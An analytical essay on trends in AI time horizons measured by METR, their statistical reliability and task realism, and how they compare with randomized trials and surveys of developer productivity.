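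In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. The first and last rows of the table are 20 months and 4.75 doublings apart, or one doubling every 4.2 months. That figure is less reliable than METR's because the two rows are based on different tasks.

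In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 because models could do most of the old ones (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the larger set as nearly saturated.

Saturation makes the horizons sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. METR warns that any figure above 16 hours on the second set is unreliable. The 27-hour figure avoids that problem because it comes from tasks that take people much longer, but because those tasks are different, the last row does not strictly continue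 the others.

### Tasks that need judgment

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers researchers can check. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people on a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments.

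One likely reason is that AI companies have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities might not have accelerated as much.

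Judgment could limit productivity even if agents become excellent at everything else. Suppose a researcher spends a third of the day deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI did all the other work instantly, the researcher would be at most three times as fast, however long the model's time horizon became.

### How reliable is the trend?

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data without that assumption. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain:

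- Allowing for the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If most people fail at a task, the times of the few who succeed make it look easier than it is.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

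An error that multiplies every task's time by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. If people with more relevant experience would need half as long for everything, a rise from 1 hour to 16 becomes a rise from half an hour to 8, which is still four doublings. But if task times are overestimated more for longer tasks, the doubling time appears too short. If more experienced people would need the same time for one-hour tasks but only a quarter of the time for 16-hour tasks, the true rise would be from 1 hour to 4. That is two doublings, so the true doubling time would be twice as long as it appeared.

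The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is. Testing this in the reanalysis would require more data from METR.

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal numbers of doublings in time horizon might not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Growth since March 2025 took place above 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons with older models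 than on the recent trend.

The data are of little use for predicting what will happen next. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results, and they match the results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Are the tasks too artificial?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI can replace skilled workers. The tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or irreversible mistakes, and their environment stays static while the agent works. On the messier half of the tasks in METR's original paper, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That result covers models up to early 2025, so it shows a gap between neat and messy work but not how well current models would do.

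Witkin also doubts the scores on the neat tasks. Most of the original tasks came from a larger collection, and METR acknowledges that around a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. The human times came from about three successful attempts per task, mostly by professional contacts of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for success and another for the fastest person only, so Witkin thinks most people would have earned more by working slowly.

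The usual reply is that these faults change the horizons but not their rate of growth. But Witkin expects experts to save the most time on long tasks, which would make the true doubling time longer. A reader who answered Witkin also pointed out that METR had found similar trends in other kinds of work. Witkin responds that those results have the same weaknesses, since many of the times are guesses and AI companies train their models for the same benchmarks.

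The reanalysis supports the reply on every point except one, which it could not test. METR's judgment tasks support Witkin's concern about realism, because models did worse when the work was less clearly defined. The series is therefore good evidence that models have improved quickly at clearly defined software tasks, but much weaker evidence that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's work.

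### Productivity estimates by date

No single group has measured productivity repeatedly in the way METR has measured time horizons. The main estimates are:

| Date | People | Comparison | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot or no Copilot | Randomized trials | 26% more tasks a week |
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | AI or no AI | Randomized trial | 0.84 times as fast |
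| From August 2025 | 10 of those developers | AI or no AI | Randomized trial with missing tasks | 1.22 times as fast (0.92 to 1.61) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | AI or no AI | Same trial | 1.04 times as fast (0.92 to 1.18) |
| January 2026 | 7 METR staff | AI or estimated time without it | AI judge reading transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on work done with Claude Code |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | AI or imagined work without it | Survey | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
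| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | AI or imagined work without it | Survey | 4 times the output |
| June–July 2026 | Developers on GitHub | Fable 5 or mostly Opus 4.8 | Natural experiment | No clear change in merge rate |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff | AI or imagined work without it | Informal polls | 12 times as fast |
| October 2026 | Anthropic as a whole | Pace before October 2025 | Index scores and internal data, assessed by METR | Models improving about twice as fast |
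| November 2026 | Participants in METR's pilot | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | Randomized, one task | 1.8 times as fast |

The apparent rise here depends more on which rows are compared than on any change in productivity. Comparing the 0.84 from early 2025 with the 12 from October 2026 gives a 14-fold rise, while using only METR's two trials with developers gives a 1.45-fold rise.

The rows measure different things, and speed on a task, tasks per week, the value of all someone's work and a company's pace of progress can change by very different amounts even if every figure is accurate. The baseline also varies. A gain of 1.8 times over Opus 4.6 doesn't belong on the same trend line as a gain of 1.22 times over no AI, because Opus 4.6 may already have made people much faster.

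Trials also understate the gain when developers withhold the tasks that suit AI best, while surveys overstate it when people overestimate their own speed. Most of the table's early rows are trials and many of the later ones are surveys, so the table would show a rise even if the true gain had stayed the same.

None of these studies randomly assigned expert engineers to work with either a 2026 model or no AI. METR's second developer trial came closest, but it began in August 2025, and METR reported its results in February 2026. The later studies compare two models or rely on estimates of how people would have worked without AI.

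### Speedup per doubling

METR's pilot with Fable 5 allows a rough calculation, because it randomly assigned two models whose abilities differ. If *R* is the speed ratio between the models and *d* is the number of doublings between their time horizons, then

speedup per doubling = log₂ R ÷ d

A result of 1 would mean that people's speed doubles whenever the time horizon doubles, and 0 would mean that a longer horizon doesn't change their speed. For the pilot, *R* is 1.8, and log₂ 1.8 is 0.85.

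Counting the doublings is harder because both horizons should come from the same tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon on the second set is about 12 hours. METR's time-horizon page lists updates only to May 2026 and has no figure for Fable 5, which came out in June. Even if METR had tested Fable 5 on the second set, a result above 16 hours would have been unreliable.

The trend can supply a substitute. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6, and four months at 3.6 months per doubling is 1.1 doublings. That would give Fable 5 a horizon of about 26 hours and a speedup per doubling of 0.76, so people would become 1.7 times as fast with each doubling. Other horizons would give very different answers:

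| Assumed horizon of Fable 5 | Doublings since Opus 4.6 | Speedup per doubling | How many times as fast after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 0.5 | 1.70 | 3.2 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| 26 hours (from the trend) | 1.1 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 48 hours | 2 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 96 hours | 3 | 0.28 | 1.2 |

These differences grow quickly over several doublings. Suppose people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet work at 0.84 times their speed without AI, as in METR's first trial, and horizons then rise from 1 hour to 27 hours. People would now be about 10 times as fast as without AI using the estimate from the trend, but only about twice as fast using the last row.

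The pilot also used only one task, which suits AI unusually well, and an exact horizon for Fable 5 would not fix that. If another task gave a ratio of 1.2, the estimate from the trend would fall from 0.76 to 0.24. One task also can't show how much the ratio varies between tasks, so the calculation can't support a forecast or an average for research work. It is mainly useful for showing that a better study would need several kinds of task, and time horizons for both models from the same set of tasks.

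### Have gains fallen behind?

Benchmark scores may have risen much faster than AI's usefulness. In Hong's test on Epoch AI's work, even the models with the highest index scores fell short of the standard for an employee. On GitHub, developers who upgraded to higher-scoring models did not clearly merge more pull requests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how agents perform at OpenAI and Google. Naam used models' scores on a capabilities index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

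The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. METR fits its curves mainly to find the 50% horizon and acknowledges that the 80% figure isn't a fully independent estimate. Some tasks that employees delegate may also be impossible, for example because they need data that doesn't exist. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which on a curve with a slope of 0.6 implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. The best models' 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 27 hours, about 11 times as long. The rise in the success rate of OpenAI's agents since March implies that their horizon doubled about every four months, nearly as fast as in METR's series. By this measure, agents are much worse at real work than at benchmark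 tasks but are improving at a similar rate.

Naam, by contrast, finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Both results could be correct if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones. In that case, people would still have to check most of the work, and their time savings could lag behind the scores, though neither calculation measures those savings.

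### Have the studies missed the gains?

Productivity may also have risen more than the trials show. In its *Progress Report*, METR says newer models appear to speed developers up considerably. It says the true effect was probably larger than its second trial measured, partly because developers had kept tasks that suited AI out of the trial.

METR states its conclusion more firmly than the trial's results support, since the confidence intervals for both groups of developers include zero change. The true gain could plausibly be larger because of the withheld tasks, but the trial doesn't show how much larger. Survey respondents report larger gains, but people have misjudged their own speed before.

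The GitHub results are also compatible with this explanation, because a merge rate does not measure time saved. METR's pilot did measure time and found a large difference between two models, as this explanation predicts, but for only one task.

### Could the gains come late and rise steeply?

Time savings may stay modest while agents fail often and then grow quickly as they become reliable. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work take 10 minutes in all, and a person discards failed work and starts again:

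| Success rate | Average time with AI | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| 70% | 28 minutes | 2.1 |
| 90% | 16 minutes | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 6.0 |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% adds 2.25 to the speed ratio, as much as raising it from 50% to 90%.
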